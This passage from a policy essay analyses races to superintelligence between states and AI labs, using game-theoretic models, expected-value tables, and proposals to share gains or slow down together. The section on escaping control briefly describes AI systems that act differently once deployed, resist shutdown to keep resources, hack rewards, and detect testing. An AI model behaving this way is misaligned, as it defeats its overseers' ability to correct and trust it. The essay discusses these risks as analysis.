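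Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on four premises. A state's rivals would feel threatened whether it controlled a superintelligent system or lost control of it. The rivals would be able to detect a project to build one before it was finished. They could disrupt the project fairly easily, by hacking or by attacking data centres. And they would rather risk retaliation than let the state finish it. If all four premises hold, no state would dare to seek what the researchers call a "strategic monopoly", meaning power so complete that even nuclear weapons don't protect others from it.

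Rendall and colleagues doubt several of these premises. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it's too late. It's unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and it's hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take that risk again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

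A speed-up inside a lab is hard to detect. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate the speed-up there, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

Even limited sabotage by a rival state could end Lab A's chance of being the only winner, since a three-month delay would wipe out its lead. But Lab B would then reach superintelligence first, so to prevent that too, the state would have to threaten every leading American lab. This would give the US government a strong reason to take control of them all.

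In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States should not race to build superintelligence, using the same assumptions as people who think it should. They assume that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that has it, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Under these assumptions, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overrule their own country's democratic institutions.

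Katzke and Futerman conclude that rivals deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that neither race and races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, an agreement not to race can last if each side can check that the other is keeping it.

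They think checking is feasible because a superintelligence project would be separate from the ordinary economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. It may not be, because Anthropic serves customers and trains new models on the same pool of chips, and an inspector who counted chips or measured electricity use couldn't tell which the company was doing. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty fanciful because a country could break out of it too easily, and being months behind might mean being behind forever. He wants democracies to build a long enough lead that they can slow down for safety.

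### The 2026 race model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would benefit from restraint. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner's system stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (the loser gets as much as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the system escapes control, both states lose *C*, measured in the same units. The system is certain to stay under control if the winner paused, but if the winner raced, the probability is *s*, set at 0.85.

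State *i*'s expected payoff against state *j* is

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*].

The chance of winning depends on who is ahead, who races, and an uncertainty parameter, σ. When σ is small, a slight advantage in capability nearly determines who wins.

Suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and two equal states both pause. Each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%. With *C* at 1, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, which is more than 0.5, so the state races. With *C* at 2, racing is worth only 0.45, so the state pauses.

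Using the formulas in the paper's appendix, the table gives the value of *C* above which equal states pause.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma, where either outcome can last. The main result is that a pause can serve a state's own interests if losing control would be bad enough compared with winning.

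Another possible outcome of an uneven race is that the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it. If the leader would win 88% of races on equal terms, it pauses once *C* passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the follower keeps racing until *C* passes about 3.6.

Believing that there will be only one winner makes restraint harder. If *W* rises from 0.7 to 1, a catastrophe would have to be twice as bad before two equal states would keep a pause. People who say that the winner takes everything may therefore help cause a race, even if they are wrong.

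In the model, however, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence without any risk and collects the prize, which is not much like a moratorium. If a pause meant that neither got the prize, and the winner would take everything, a state would break the pause whenever *C* was below 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, far above the 1.6 in the top row. Roussel and colleagues also say σ covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds.

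They acknowledge other simplifications. The model has only two states, which choose just once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and the race ends when one of them wins. Earlier work suggests that more competitors would make restraint harder. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

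Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing polls, expert warnings and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, argues that America's adversaries would continue even if the US slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

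### If the system escapes its makers' control

If Lab A lost control of its AI, nobody would win, because the lab can't collect profits from a system that ignores it. Rendall and colleagues explain how this might happen. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, but they can't see why a system behaves well, so it may behave differently once it is in use. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it could resist its makers without being hostile towards them. Current systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards, and can often tell when somebody is testing them.

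Estimates of the danger vary. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but that includes outcomes other than loss of control. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% for a race, based partly on surveys of AI researchers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it didn't exist.

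The effect on Lab A is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that being first is worth $10 trillion to its owners if the system stays under control, and being second is worth nothing. Suppose they also consider loss of control as bad as losing $100 trillion, whichever lab causes it.

| Case | Risk of losing control | Expected value to Lab A's owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A is first | 15% | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −$6.5 trillion |
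| Lab B is first | 15% | −0.15 × 100 = −$15 trillion |
| Lab A cuts corners and is first | 25% | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100 = −$17.5 trillion |
| Both labs wait, with an even chance of being first | 1% | 0.5 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +$4 trillion |

Winning the race has a negative expected value for Lab A, but it is $8.5 trillion better than letting Lab B win. So Lab A can have a sound reason to race even though its owners would be better off if nobody did. If Lab B would otherwise reach superintelligence with a 15% risk, Lab A gains by cutting corners to get there first only if its own risk stays below about 23%.

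The result depends heavily on how bad the owners think losing control would be. If they thought it only as bad as winning is good, being first with a 15% risk of losing control would be worth $7 trillion. An owner who counted only money would consider the loss even smaller, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, and the rest of the world would bear most of the harm.

Taxing the winner makes the race less dangerous. If Lab A expected to keep only half of the $10 trillion, it would accept at most a 19% risk to get ahead of Lab B.

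### Promises to share the gains or slow down

Labs could also promise in advance to give up part of their gains. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University proposed a Windfall Clause, a contract under which an AI company would give away a share of its profits if they grew to a substantial part of the world economy. Suppose the clause took half of yearly profit above $1.2 trillion, which is about 1% of world output. Lab A would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion and $900 billion on a profit of $3 trillion.

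A lab's promise to share its gains is easy to sign while nobody expects to owe anything, and the eventual winner would have a strong reason to escape it. The promise would be more credible if it bound any company that later bought the lab or its technology, and if an independent body could inspect the accounts and sue. It would be better still for the lab to hand over shares at the start, so that the beneficiaries already owned their part. None of these measures would help against a lab powerful enough to ignore the courts.

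OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns was a working promise of this kind, because everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI replaced the cap with a 26% shareholding for the OpenAI Foundation, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Which arrangement gives more away depends on how much the company is worth. If investors under the cap were entitled to $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would receive nothing from a company worth $1 trillion and $9 trillion from one worth $10 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth $260 billion in the first case and $2.6 trillion in the second.

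OpenAI's cap on investor returns would have shared far more of the gains in exactly the case where one lab wins everything. It didn't last because OpenAI and its investors could agree to change it, and state attorneys general were the main outside check. To last, a future cap would need beneficiaries with the legal power to block changes.

Proposals to slow down together have the same weakness. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Altman said he agreed. But each lab gains if the others slow down and it doesn't, and competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. A credible agreement would need legal permission, inspectors who could see internal models as well as released ones, and penalties larger than the gain from cheating. It would also have to include China, or at least make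 Chinese progress visible enough that American labs didn't assume the worst.

A ceiling on capability would let Lab B catch up while Lab A waited, but a limit on the rate of growth, which the SAFE Act would allow, could preserve Lab A's lead. If a rule let each lab double its effective compute only once a year, and it took effect while Lab A was eight times ahead, as in the earlier month-by-month example, Lab A could stay eight times ahead for as long as the rule lasted.

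Most of the SAFE Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Only those powers would be in force soon enough to affect a lab with a three-month lead.
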